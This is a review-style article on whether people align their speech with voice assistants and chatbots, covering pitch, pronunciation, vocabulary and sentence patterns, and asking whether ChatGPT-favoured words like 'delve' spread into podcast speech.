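The students lengthened their words, raised their pitch and varied it more when they repeated enthusiastic versions, whether the speaker was Alexa or the human. The table shows the difference between the enthusiastic and flat versions, first in the recordings and then in the students' repetitions. The students' figures are calculated from the study's published coefficients. A semitone is the step between neighbouring keys on a piano.

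| Measure | Alexa's recordings | Students repeating Alexa | Human's recordings | Students repeating the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | 224 ms | 69 ms | 103 ms | 33 ms |
| Average pitch | 0.2 semitones | 0.2 semitones | 3.9 semitones | 0.6 semitones |
| Variation in pitch | 0.5 semitones | 0.2 semitones | 1.6 semitones | 0.4 semitones |

Alexa stretched its enthusiastic words about twice as much as the human did, and the students stretched theirs about twice as much in response. In both cases they covered a little under a third of the difference. The human changed her pitch far more than Alexa did, and the students changed theirs more in response to her, though much less than she did. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the students were responding to what they heard, and that whether it came from a person or a device made little difference.

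One result doesn't quite fit. The students made their enthusiastic words about nine milliseconds shorter when repeating Alexa than when repeating the human, although the two voices' words were about the same length. Perhaps the students expected a machine to sound clipped.

These changes are much larger than an AXB score of 53% might suggest. The material is surely part of the reason. People are more likely to perform an enthusiastic "wowzer" than the word "wren", and some students may have copied the enthusiasm on purpose, or caught the mood and expressed it in their own way. The experiment shows that people follow a lively synthetic voice when they repeat its words, but not that they would become livelier while asking it about the weather.

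### One pronunciation at a time

Gessinger and colleagues could study features of pronunciation separately because German speakers vary in how they pronounce some words. Many end *Essig* ("vinegar") with a soft "ch" sound, and many others with a "k". The researchers first identified which ending each of the 56 participants preferred, then mostly played them sentences with the other one.

Some participants heard two human speakers. Others heard voices made by diphone synthesis, which joins short snippets of recorded speech, and the rest heard voices from a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of speech. Nobody was told whether the voices were real or synthetic. The next table shows how often participants used the same ending as the voice before, during and after the shadowing task.

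| Voice | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10% | 39% | 23% |
| Diphone synthesis | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| Statistical model | 8% | 40% | 12% |

All three groups changed their ending in about 30% of cases. The change was as large for the statistical voices as for the others but was not statistically significant, probably because the people in that group differed more from one another. An ending is easy to hear, and German speakers can produce both versions, which may be why so many participants switched.

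Results for the finer features were less consistent. Participants aligned with the vowels and melody of the human and statistical voices but not with those of the diphone voices. In word timing, they clearly aligned with the human and diphone voices, but the effect for the statistical voices was uncertain. When a voice pronounced a vowel that Germans normally drop from words like *begleiten* ("accompany"), participants sometimes copied the human speakers but showed no sign of copying the synthetic ones.

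A voice doesn't have to sound natural to produce alignment. On a scale from 1 to 8, participants rated the naturalness of the diphone voices at about 3 and that of the human voices at about 6, yet they picked up the *Essig* ending from both. However, the researchers had copied the melody and timing of the human recordings onto the synthetic ones, so participants who aligned with the melody of a synthetic voice were aligning with a human melody. The results might have been different with a computer-generated melody.

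Participants aligned with the voice during the task, then mostly went back to their own way of speaking once it stopped. Gessinger and colleagues call this later change divergence, which may mislead, because participants mostly did not move further from the voice than they had been at the start. Their return also makes the main result more convincing. If their first readings had merely been untypical, their later readings should have stayed close to the shadowed ones. Instead, the group who heard the statistical voices went from 40% back to 12%.

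### When the group doesn't change

Purnomo, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Speaker Accommodations Towards VUI Voices*, used a setup closer to how people use an assistant. (VUI stands for voice user interface.) Over Zoom, participants read out questions such as "Where can I buy pots and pans?" and heard a spoken answer that repeated some of the words. They all believed they were talking to a working system.

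The researchers used two Amazon voices, a standard one and a more human-like one generated by a neural network. They doubled the standard voice's voice onset time (the length of the puff of air after consonants like *p*) and halved the neural voice's. Participants who aligned should therefore have lengthened the puff with the standard voice and shortened it with the neural one. As a group, the 25 people whose recordings were good enough to analyse did neither, and their pitch did not change reliably. Some individuals seemed to shift, but in no consistent direction.

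This result is still informative. In most of the other experiments, people repeated a word straight after hearing it, which they rarely do in daily life. Here they spoke first and heard the answer afterwards, so any alignment had to last until a later question with different words. That test is much harder but also more realistic. If people aligned strongly with assistants in daily use, we might have expected to see some alignment here.

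However, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The baseline was only two practice questions, and participants heard only thirteen answers from each voice. The neural voice always had the short puff and the standard voice the long one, so the experiment couldn't separate people's responses to the puff from their responses to the voice. The result counts against a large, general shift in pitch or voice onset time during short exchanges, but it is compatible with the small changes found in shadowing tasks.

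### Alignment or just speaking clearly?

Device-directed speech can look like alignment, and it can also hide alignment that is really there.

In *Acoustic-phonetic properties of Siri- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Segedin and Zellou, 2022), participants said sentences such as "The word is Todd" to a recorded Siri voice and a recorded woman. Both appeared to mishear some of the words, equally often. Participants may have expected Siri to have more trouble, since 23 other students who listened to the two voices rated Siri about 40 points lower out of 100 on how well it would understand them.

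Participants spoke to Siri more loudly than to the woman, at a lower average pitch and with a narrower pitch range. The researchers had set both partners' recordings to the same loudness, so the extra volume can't be alignment. The narrower range can't easily be alignment either, because Siri's range was no narrower than the woman's. But the lower pitch may be alignment, because Siri's voice was about four semitones lower than the woman's.

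An earlier German experiment, which Cohn and colleagues describe, makes this more plausible. Eran Raveh and colleagues analysed recordings of people who made appointments and answered quiz questions with Alexa and a human helper. They too spoke more loudly to the machine, but at a higher pitch. Alexa's voice was female and the helper was a man, so Raveh's team suggested that people might have been aligning. In the other experiment, the machine had the lower voice and people lowered their pitch when speaking to it. Alignment would explain both pitch changes, whereas a fixed way of talking to machines would not. These are only two experiments, and they differed in language and task, but the pattern is worth testing.

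Findings on speaking rate are mixed. Some researchers have found that people talk more slowly to machines. But Siegert and colleagues found shorter vowels when people booked a restaurant through what they believed was a computer, and Raveh's team found no difference in rate. The most consistent finding from comparisons of adults talking to people and to machines is that they speak louder to machines.

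Clear speech can hide alignment. In an invented example, a man's words last 500 milliseconds on average when he talks to his wife. When he talks to a fast-talking assistant, its pace leads him to shorten them by 20 milliseconds, but he also lengthens them by 30 to make himself understood, so they average 510. A researcher who compared the two conversations would conclude that he had diverged from the assistant, although he had aligned with it.

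The expressive Alexa experiment avoided this problem because the same machine spoke in two styles, which is another reason to take its result seriously.

### Newer voices

Most of these experiments used voices that now sound dated. Apple has since updated the female Siri voice, and the German voices were old-fashioned even at the time. Purnomo and colleagues' experiment did use neural voices, and participants as a group did not change. In the study of accents, the two American voices were neural, and participants diverged from them. Both results could mean that people don't align with better voices, but each has other possible explanations. Some systems can now copy a person's voice from about fifteen seconds of recorded speech.

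People align with recordings of humans, and on some features they also align with synthetic voices that they find plainly unnatural. They should therefore align with voices that fall between the two.

A gap between humans and machines is less likely to last in its present form. Any part that comes from the quality of the recording should shrink as synthetic speech improves. The rest would depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine, and the two experiments on labels gave conflicting results about the effect of that knowledge. People may also stop speaking so loudly and carefully once they trust a system to understand them, although habits from years of being misheard could take a while to fade.

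The size of the effect in a long conversation with a voice chatbot is much harder to predict. Someone who talks to one for an hour hears far more speech than a participant who shadows twelve words, and much of it may be as lively as Alexa's "awesome". Both could increase alignment. But people mostly choose their own words in conversation, and alignment that appears when they repeat a word immediately may be too weak to appear a minute later. Mehlman and colleagues' experiment used a scripted alien, so it can't settle how people respond to a machine that composes its own replies.

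Voice copying makes it easier to separate three things that the comparison of Siri with Melissa mixed up, namely whether the partner was a human or a machine, how it sounded, and the peculiarities of the two voices. Researchers could now record Melissa, make a synthetic copy of her voice, and play both versions to people, labelling either one as a human or a machine. Repeating this with several dozen voices could show whether people respond to the synthetic sound, the idea of a machine, or the peculiarities of an individual voice.

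## Do people adopt a machine's words and sentence patterns during a conversation?

Adults readily adopt a machine's words, and this is much easier to see than the small changes in pitch or vowel length. People also copy a machine's sentence patterns. In several older experiments, people copied a partner more when they believed it was a computer, and more still when the computer seemed basic. It is doubtful whether this holds for today's chatbots, which plainly understand what people type.

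### Counting words

Researchers usually study lexical alignment with a picture game. They choose objects that have a name nearly everyone uses and an unusual but acceptable alternative, such as "bench" and "seat". The participant and an unseen partner take turns typing the name of a picture and picking out the picture the other has named. The partner calls the bench a "seat", and a few turns later the participant has to name the bench. Hardly anyone would call it a "seat" unprompted, so the experimenter can measure alignment by counting how often participants do.

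In *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010) review several experiments of this kind from their own laboratory. They told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a computer. The partner was always the same program sending prepared answers, so any difference had to come from what participants believed.

A 2004 version of the experiment was set up to discourage alignment. Participants named each object twice before their partner did, always using the common name, and each time saw on the screen that the partner had picked the right picture. The partner then used an unusual name for the object. When participants named it again, those who thought their partner was a computer switched to the unusual name 67% of the time, compared with 15% for those who thought it was a person.

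### Copying a sentence pattern

In 1982 the psychologists Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter telephoned Dutch shopkeepers to ask when they closed. Shopkeepers asked "At what time does your shop close?" tended to answer "At five o'clock", while those asked "What time does your shop close?" tended to answer "Five o'clock". Both answers mean the same thing, so the shopkeepers were copying the form of the question.

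The picture game can also measure whether people copy sentence patterns. The partner describes a scene as either "the chef handing the swimmer the jug" or "the chef handing the jug to the swimmer". The participant then describes a different scene, such as a pirate showing a sailor a cake, and the experimenter notes which pattern they use. The two descriptions may share no nouns or verbs, so the participant can copy the pattern without copying the words.

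People are more likely to repeat a partner's sentence pattern when they also use the same verb. According to *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025), people using the same verb repeated the pattern about 80% of the time. If the partner used each of two patterns half the time and had no influence, participants who used only those patterns would match the partner 50% of the time, whichever pattern they preferred. Against that baseline, the effect is about 30 percentage points.

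In 2003, Branigan and colleagues ran this version with partners presented as either people or computers. Participants copied both equally when the verbs differed, but copied the computer more when the verb was the same.

Priming can explain the alignment that was equal for human and computer partners, because it should work the same way whoever the partner is, but it doesn't explain the extra alignment with the computer. Branigan and colleagues suggest that a repeated verb, together with seeing their own sentences on the screen, made participants more aware that they could choose between sentence patterns, and that they needed this awareness to choose the pattern they thought a computer would understand.

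Consistent with this suggestion, when asked after such experiments, people very rarely report having noticed that they copied a partner's sentence patterns. They occasionally notice alignment in things closer to meaning.

### A basic computer and an advanced one

If people copy a computer's words because they doubt its abilities, they should copy a less capable computer more than a capable one. Pearson, Hu and colleagues (2006) tested this with 20 people in *Adaptive language behavior in HCI* (human-computer interaction). All of them knew they were playing the naming game with a computer, and each saw one of two start-up screens while waiting. One screen announced a "Basic version", with a copyright date of 1987 and a magazine review that praised its low price. The other announced an "Advanced version: Professional edition", with the current year and a review that praised its features.

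The program then behaved identically for everyone and made no mistakes, but participants rated the "advanced" version as more competent and used the "basic" version's words more often. The sample was small, at twenty people. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan and colleagues, 2011) reports five further experiments, some typed and some spoken. People again aligned more with partners they believed were computers than with those they believed were human, and more with computers presented as less capable.

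These results favour the functional view, that people align to be understood. Priming alone would not produce a difference between the two start-up screens, because participants read the same words in both cases. People who aligned to be friendly would have no obvious reason to align more with a computer than with a person, or more with the cheap computer than with the other one.

People also make this adjustment for human partners. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mandarin speakers reused the words of a child or a non-native adult more than those of a native adult. The recordings ruled out some other explanations, such as a difference in how memorable the names were.

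One detail of the 2004 experiment fits the functional view less well. The supposed computer had already understood the common name twice, so participants had no practical need to give it up. People do take such evidence into account with human partners. In a related experiment, they aligned more with a supposed non-native speaker, but only until they saw that this partner understood their own words. Branigan and colleagues conclude that people start with a cautious view of a computer's abilities and are slow to revise it. Participants may also have treated the computer's latest word as the official one, as people do with the labels on a menu. They would still be making sure the machine understood, but their choice of word would depend less on how clever they thought it was.

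### Bus passengers and office supplies

Parent and Eskenazi (2010), in *Lexical entrainment of real users in the let's go spoken dialog system*, studied callers to Let's Go, an automated telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh. These callers needed an answer, whereas people in a laboratory have little at stake. A year of transcribed calls showed that callers adapted their vocabulary to the system's. That alone is weak evidence of influence, because a caller and a bus line will share many words anyway. The researchers then changed the words the system used, and callers' words shifted too. This is much more convincing, although the callers before and after the change were not the same people.

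Stoyanchev and Stent (2009), in *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, found that callers to the same line also copied the way it stated times. They suggested that a system could recognise more of what callers say by leading them towards certain forms and listening for those forms.

The best figures on the size of the effect come from Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023), in *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*. They had 120 students order supplies for a company by typing to a simulated agent. The agent first named eight items, and the student picked each one from a catalogue. Then they swapped roles, and the student named the same eight items in a new order. Across six rounds, 23 of the items had two acceptable names, and the agent always used the less common one. For example, it used "sofa" because the students were American and "couch" was their usual word.

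The researchers divided the students into four groups of 30. One group, the baseline, never saw the agent's names. The other three differed in what happened when a student used the common name.

| Group | How often students used the less common name |
|---|---|
| Never saw the agent's names | 21.7% |
| Agent always understood the common name | 66.5% |
| Agent understood it half of the time | 72.2% |
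| Agent never understood it | 76.4% |

Seeing the agent's word raised its use by about 45 percentage points, even when the common name worked just as well. Rejecting the common name added only another 10 points. Students aligned from the start, and the rate of alignment did not change reliably over the session.

Ostrand and colleagues doubt that priming explains all of this, because an average of seven other items came between the agent's "sofa" and the student's, and because the agent's feedback made a difference. They suggest that students arrived expecting the agent to understand very little. They may be right, but no group ordered from a human, and people might well use a human colleague's "sofa" too when ordering from the same catalogue. The experiment therefore shows strong alignment with an agent, but not that people align more with agents than with humans.

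People also keep using a machine's words for a while within a conversation. In 1996 the psychologist Susan Brennan had people query a database through what they thought was a computer. They adopted its terms in 25% to 80% of cases, depending on the condition, even when it had not questioned their own, and they kept using the computer's terms after talking about several other things. Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025), in *Will AI shape the way we speak?*, regard it as an open question whether people carry such words into conversations with others.

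### When it makes no difference that the partner is a machine

*Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes spoken experiments in which people copied a computer partner's words and sentence patterns, but no more than they copied a human partner's. They also aligned no more with a robotic voice than with a more human-like one, although people had rated the robotic voice as less competent. These results conflict with the spoken experiments by Branigan and colleagues, and suggest that people may doubt a partner's competence without changing how they talk to it.

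The result may depend on what people are copying. Dunn and Cai (2025), in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, studied unnecessary detail, such as saying "the blue square" when there is only one square. In all three experiments, participants added more of this detail when their partner did. Wu and Cai report that this tendency was about as strong with a supposed computer as with a supposed person. Participants may have seen less reason to treat the two partners differently because a computer would recognise a word like "blue".

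*Comparison of Lexical Alignment with a Teachable Robot* (Asano, Litman and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence against the idea that people align out of friendliness. Students explained ratio problems over Zoom to a robot called Emma, either alone or in pairs, and those who took up more of her expressions felt less rapport with her. The researchers suggest that students fell back on Emma's words when she seemed stuck, and getting stuck repeatedly could also have made her less likeable. With 38 students and a modest correlation, this is only a hint. The measure also counted the reuse of words like "that" and "can", which students could not have avoided in half an hour of conversation.

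### Chatbots that copy their users

Unlike the scripted machines in most of these experiments, a chatbot can adopt its user's words, so each can align with the other. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured each direction separately in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, with up to 5,000 conversations per language.

Blevins' measure compares how often people use a kind of word in general with how often they use it just after their partner has. If 20% of a user's messages contain a negative such as "not" or "never", but 28% of those that follow a negative from the chatbot do, the score is the difference, 0.08. The next table gives the English results for common nouns and for function words, which are small grammatical words such as "the" and "not".

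| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday conversations | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking others for technical help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving technical help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

Users followed ChatGPT's wording about as closely as people follow each other's. ChatGPT followed its users' function words about twice as closely as they followed ChatGPT's, and their nouns three times as closely. This held in every language studied.

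The figures for users are hard to interpret, however. If someone writes "sofa", ChatGPT repeats it, and the person writes it again, the measure counts this as the user following ChatGPT, although the user wrote the word first. Because ChatGPT repeats its users' nouns so much, this probably happens often and makes users look more influenced than they are. Many nouns will also recur simply because the topic has not changed. The human conversations also had different topics and speakers from the ChatGPT ones, so the similar scores do not prove that the same person would align equally with a chatbot and a human.

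A fairer way to compare models with people is to give both the same conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), Blevins and two colleagues had models fill in one speaker's turns in dialogues between humans. The models' replies overlapped with the preceding turn much more than the original human replies did. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reports that models similarly scored higher than humans on overlap in sentence structure, but not on a measure called conditional reuse. Two turns can share a structure just because it is common, so a large overlap does not necessarily mean that a model is responding to the user's grammar.

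A machine that copies its user's words could make the user align with it more. If a customer types "couch" and the chatbot answers with "couch", the word becomes more active in her mind, and she is more likely to use it again. In 2010, Branigan and colleagues predicted that alignment would reinforce itself in this way. *Talk to me on my level* reports that people did align more with a chatbot that aligned with them, and also found the work less demanding. But the repeated word is often the user's own. To measure the chatbot's influence, an experimenter has to make it introduce a word the user would not have chosen, as the picture game does.

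### Does the belief effect survive?

People in 2004 had good reason to doubt that a computer would understand them. Users of current chatbots have much less reason, since a chatbot can usually understand both "bench" and "seat", even when they are misspelled. Wu and Cai argue that if people aligned more with computers because they believed computers were limited, this effect should weaken as that belief fades. Blevins' results are compatible with this argument, although the conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

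The most direct evidence is a spoken experiment by Li (2025), which Wu and Cai describe. All participants talked with the same person, but some believed they were talking to an AI. Those participants copied their partner's sentence patterns less than the others did, the reverse of the older finding. This may be because people no longer feel they have to help the machine but still have social reasons to align with a person. However, this is a single experiment, and it tested sentence patterns, where the older difference had appeared only with repeated verbs.

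A recent experiment with a voice chatbot suggests otherwise. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues had 78 university students of German look for differences between two pictures of a haunted house, once with a classmate and once with an OpenAI voice model. The students adopted more words and grammatical patterns from the AI than from their classmates. The AI talked far more than the classmates did, but the students still copied its patterns more after the researchers adjusted for that.

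This is unlikely to be the old effect, because the machine probably spoke better German than these students did. Wu and Cai cite two studies in which language learners, unlike native speakers, aligned more with native partners than with non-native ones. Learners have good reason to borrow from someone who knows the language well. Some of the borrowed words may also have been new to the students, in which case they were learning rather than aligning.

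The belief effect has therefore probably weakened, and may have disappeared, for chatbots that people trust to understand them. This would fit the functional view, which predicts that people stop making allowances for a partner who doesn't need them. They should still make allowances for a bus information line or a car that keeps mishearing them. Alignment that comes from priming should remain in either case. Researchers could test whether the belief effect has weakened by repeating the start-up-screen experiment with a current chatbot, presenting it to one group as an old model, to another as the newest, and to a third as a person.

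## Does talking with machines change how people speak afterwards?

Most of the alignment described so far happened while the machine was still talking, or within a few turns. If a man who has always said "couch" buys a voice assistant that says "sofa", he may start saying "sofa" to it (alignment). For this to change how he speaks in the long term, he has to keep saying it when the assistant is silent (persistence), and the effect of many such conversations has to build up instead of fading between them (accumulation). For the language around him to change too, his friends and colleagues have to pick up "sofa" from him (spread).

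There is good evidence that people align their speech with a machine's when they talk to it. The best evidence that this persists afterwards covers a few minutes and concerns word choice. Gessinger and colleagues found that people mostly went back to their own pronunciation after the task. Whether the effects build up in individual speakers over time is largely untested. Several researchers have found that words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common in public speech after its release. We would expect this if such words spread from ChatGPT into speech, but we cannot tell from recordings where the speakers got them.

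Alignment with a chatbot can be partial. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people who used a chatbot for a navigation task did not take on its general style or vocabulary. Their language matched the chatbot's only in certain categories, such as words for positive emotions.

### After a three-minute break

The strongest evidence that people keep a machine's wording afterwards comes from an experiment in a later version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot. In each of twelve rounds, the chatbot described one of six pictures in writing, and the participant picked out the picture and then described it aloud. Without telling participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup"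 or "fix" and "repair", and they randomly assigned which word each participant saw.

During the game, participants used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used the alternative. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Afterwards, with no chatbot present, they described new pictures for a person who would supposedly play the game later. The figures were then 58% and 23%, so the gap fell only from 44 percentage points to 35. In the last task, participants chose which of two words they preferred for a picture. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time and the other word 37% of the time, a gap of 26 points.

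The words people saw were assigned at random, so their earlier habits cannot explain the difference. Wu and Cai point out that alignment is partly specific to the partner, so it is a little surprising that most of the effect remained when the listener changed from a chatbot to a human.

But the imagined listener was another player of the same game, and participants may have treated the chatbot's words as the game's vocabulary. They might have gone back to "cup" in everyday conversation as soon as they left the computer. Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment, in which repeated use strengthens a word in long-term memory. Three minutes is too short to distinguish that from priming that had not yet worn off, and they acknowledge that they captured only an early signal.

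Only 15 of the 496 participants reported noticing anything unusual about the chatbot's choice of words. Yakura and colleagues take this as a sign that people adopted the words without meaning to. That is plausible, but the question was about the chatbot's language, not the participants' own. Someone could deliberately repeat "mug" to be understood without finding the chatbot's use of the word unusual.

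### "Delve" in podcasts

Yakura and colleagues also searched recorded speech for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. They first analysed academic talks on YouTube, a collection that now has 360,445 talks. Because academics often read from a script, they later turned to podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes that seemed to contain spontaneous conversation, about 737,000 hours of audio.

To identify the words, they took texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed and asked several OpenAI models to polish, improve or rephrase them. They then compared how many texts contained each word before and after editing. A word's score is

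ln(odds in edited texts) − ln(odds in original texts)

where the odds are the share of texts with the word divided by the share without it. Suppose a word appears in 1 of 1,000 original texts and in 50 of 1,000 edited ones. Its odds have risen about 53-fold, which gives a score of about 4. "Delve" scored above 4, and words such as "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5.

Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so simply comparing speech before and after ChatGPT's release would be misleading. The researchers therefore estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They looked for words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids and that had followed the same trend as "delve" over the six years before the release. They combined the frequencies of these words to match that of "delve" as closely as possible, then tracked the combination, which economists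 call a synthetic control, after the release. They left out words similar in meaning to "delve", because a speaker who switches from "explore" to "delve" changes the frequency of both.

The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below this estimate. The last six months run to April 2026.

| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months |
|---|---|---|
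| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all topics | +9% | −35% |

The rise in science and technology podcasts is the most certain, with an estimated range of 22% to 63%. When the researchers applied the same procedure to 100 neutral words, none departed from its estimate as sharply as "delve" did. The rise in education podcasts was just short of statistical significance, and "delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts.

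Other favoured words became more common too. Of the 36 with the highest scores, 28 rose in science and technology podcasts and 8 fell. Counting only the clear changes, 13 rose and 2 fell. At their peaks, these words were typically about 50% more common than estimated, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed up.

However, words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, which matters for the fear that everyone will end up talking alike. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), a theoretical paper on how language models might influence language change, argues that a claim of growing uniformity needs evidence that competing alternatives are becoming less diverse, which a rise in "delve" alone does not provide.

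### A smaller study with similar results

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts, about 22 million words in total. They took equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022. They used a list from earlier research of 34 words that language models overuse, and 20 of these occurred in the recordings.

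Fourteen of the 20 words became more common and six became less common. On average, their use rose by about 23%, while the use of 87 words with similar meanings rose by about 3%, an increase that could easily be chance. Five of the individual increases were statistically significant, including those for "surpass", "boast" and "align". "Realm" and "crucial", which chatbots also favour, became significantly less common.

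The rise in "delve" was 47%, close to what Yakura and colleagues found, but it was not statistically significant here. The published rates work out to only about 31 uses before 2022 and 50 afterwards. The increase was also small in absolute terms. At 150 words a minute, a listener would hear one extra "delve" in roughly 80 hours of talk.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with chatbots. Anderson and colleagues note that people may be saying "align" more because they are discussing how to align AI with human values. Lex Fridman's interview show also supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so the speaking habits of its host and guests count for more in the later period.

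### Scripts, older trends and reading

If a speaker reads out a text that a chatbot wrote, we can't use it to judge the speaker's own vocabulary. Gizmodo reports a possible example from the British Parliament, where members said "I rise to speak", a phrase associated with American legislators, 26 times on one day in June. Critics suspected that ChatGPT had written the speeches.

Yakura and colleagues tried to remove scripted material. They required at least two speakers and several exchanges, and trained a program to recognise spontaneous speech, which it did with about 90% accuracy. But they applied both checks only to the middle of each episode. If a host read out an introduction drafted by ChatGPT and then chatted freely with a guest, the episode would pass, and one "delve" in the introduction would be enough for it to be counted as containing the word.

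AI-written scripts could make a word more common in podcasts even if nobody changes how they talk. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 episodes contained "delve" before ChatGPT. If hosts then used AI-written introductions in 100 of the 1,000, and a tenth of those introductions included the word, the total would rise to about 30, an increase of 50%. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their podcasts also contain some scripted advertisements and prepared questions.

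However, the use of "delve" has since fallen well below its expected level. Scripts explain this poorly, because they can add the word to a podcast but can hardly remove it from the conversation that follows. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once they associated it with AI. OpenAI's newer models also use it less. If people are avoiding it, they are responding to chatbots' language, but in this case by moving away from it.

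Another possibility is that the words were becoming popular anyway. Anderson and colleagues point out that many were already on the rise, and that chatbots may have amplified an existing trend. Yakura and colleagues' method accounts for a steady rise, because the blended words had followed the same course. They also repeated the analysis with 28 dates before ChatGPT's release, and found almost no change in the favoured words after any of them. One word could still have taken off by coincidence in 2023, but it is unlikely that so many of the favoured words did.

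Reading is harder to rule out. A podcast guest who says "delve" may never have used a chatbot but may have read the word in emails, reports and articles that other people wrote with one. Such texts are now common enough to affect writing in general. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, including news articles and academic papers, which found that writing became less varied after ChatGPT appeared. The word may also have spread from person to person, for example if the guest picked it up from a colleague.

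The experiment shows that a chatbot can lead someone to use a word in speech for at least a few minutes, and the podcasts show that people's speech probably changed. It is reasonable to connect the two findings, but neither shows how much of the change came from conversations with chatbots. Even in the experiment, participants read the chatbot's words rather than heard them.

### "We just sound like bots"

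Press reports in 2026 often went further than the research. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) cited a study of writing alongside the podcast research and said that words ChatGPT tends to use were appearing more in "everyday conversation". Podcast hosts and guests are speaking to an audience, though, and may speak differently at home.

In late August, several outlets reported that talking to AI makes people more robotic (e.g. Tangermann, 2026, *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic*). The reports were based on a paper about customer-service robots by Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues in *AI & Society*. The paper is entirely theoretical, and the researchers did not test anyone (Nield, 2026, *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*). However, the University of Birmingham's press release, *Interacting with customer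 service AI can make people act more like robots*, said they had "found" that such robots can reshape how customers see themselves.

Ozturkcan and colleagues suggest that people instinctively mirror how a robot communicates, which would be alignment if they did it in speech. They also suggest that customers drop their quirks because a robot responds best to simple, predictable requests. Simplifying a request is closer to device-directed speech, and a customer could do it without sounding like the robot.

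Other reports rely on personal experience. In Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal article, the Swedish investor Sara Wimmercranz recalls telling a meeting that it was not just a morning catch-up but a reset. She recognised the contrast as a chatbot habit and said, "We just sound like bots."

She may be right about herself. But people used this construction long before chatbots did, and someone who has learned to associate it with AI will notice it more often. Without recordings of her earlier meetings, no one can tell whether she uses it more than before.

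Some of the other anecdotes describe effects other than copying. The consultant Allie K. Miller says that company founders who give chatbots very short instructions have begun to talk to people in the same way, with questions like "Why no bullets?" Chatbots don't talk like that, so if the story is accurate, the founders have carried over their own way of giving commands. Another founder keeps a tally on an office whiteboard of the chatbot phrases his team uses, a small example of the avoidance that may have made "delve" unpopular.

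### Glasgow and *EastEnders*

Television is the nearest precedent for effects on pronunciation. In *Television can also be a factor in language change* (2013), Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues investigated why teenagers in Glasgow had begun to use two pronunciations common in London, where the soap opera *EastEnders* is set. The teenagers were saying "f" for "th", so that "think" becomes "fink", and replacing the "l" in words like "milk" with a vowel.

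The researchers recorded 36 adolescents aged 11 to 16 and 12 adults, all from one working-class district, reading word lists and chatting with a friend. They also asked them about television, leisure, and friends and relatives elsewhere, then looked at which of these factors predicted the London features in their speech.

The sounds around the "th" or "l" and its position in the word mattered most, followed by the social practices the teenagers took part in. Next came strong psychological engagement with *EastEnders*, which the researchers measured by asking, for example, how much people liked the programme and who their favourite character was. Contact with people in England had a weaker link. According to the University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change* (2013), viewers had to watch regularly and care about the characters, rather than simply be exposed to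 the programme.

These are correlations, so the influence could run the other way. In Glasgow, the London features had come to suggest tough, streetwise youth. A teenager who liked that image might adopt the accent and enjoy *EastEnders* for the same reason, without having learned the accent from the show.

*Bridging the gap(s)* (Stuart-Smith, 2017) adds further reasons for caution. The features had appeared occasionally in Glasgow since the 1950s, so television could have sped up the change but did not begin it. The teenagers used them more than the *EastEnders* characters did, and found it very difficult to imitate the characters when asked. Vowels showed no link with television. For a third London feature, the "v" in "bruvver", the link disappeared when the researchers left out one unusually innovative speaker. Stuart-Smith concludes that there is still no accepted explanation of how television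 could change pronunciation without deliberate copying.

### Would a talking machine have more influence?

Székely and colleagues argue that conversational agents are likely to influence speech more than television does, because people align when they talk to someone, and television viewers only listen. Linguists believe that repeated alignment between speakers of different dialects can change how individuals, and eventually communities, talk. If the same happens with machines, a company could spread an accent or a manner of speaking by building it into a popular voice.

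There are other reasons to expect a strong influence. Someone who talks to an agent every day practises any new pronunciation immediately, whereas a viewer of *EastEnders* has to wait for a conversation. Some users also grow attached to AI companions, which might have the same effect as the teenagers' engagement with their favourite characters. Because millions of people can talk to the same voice, even a slight influence on each would shift their speech in the same direction.

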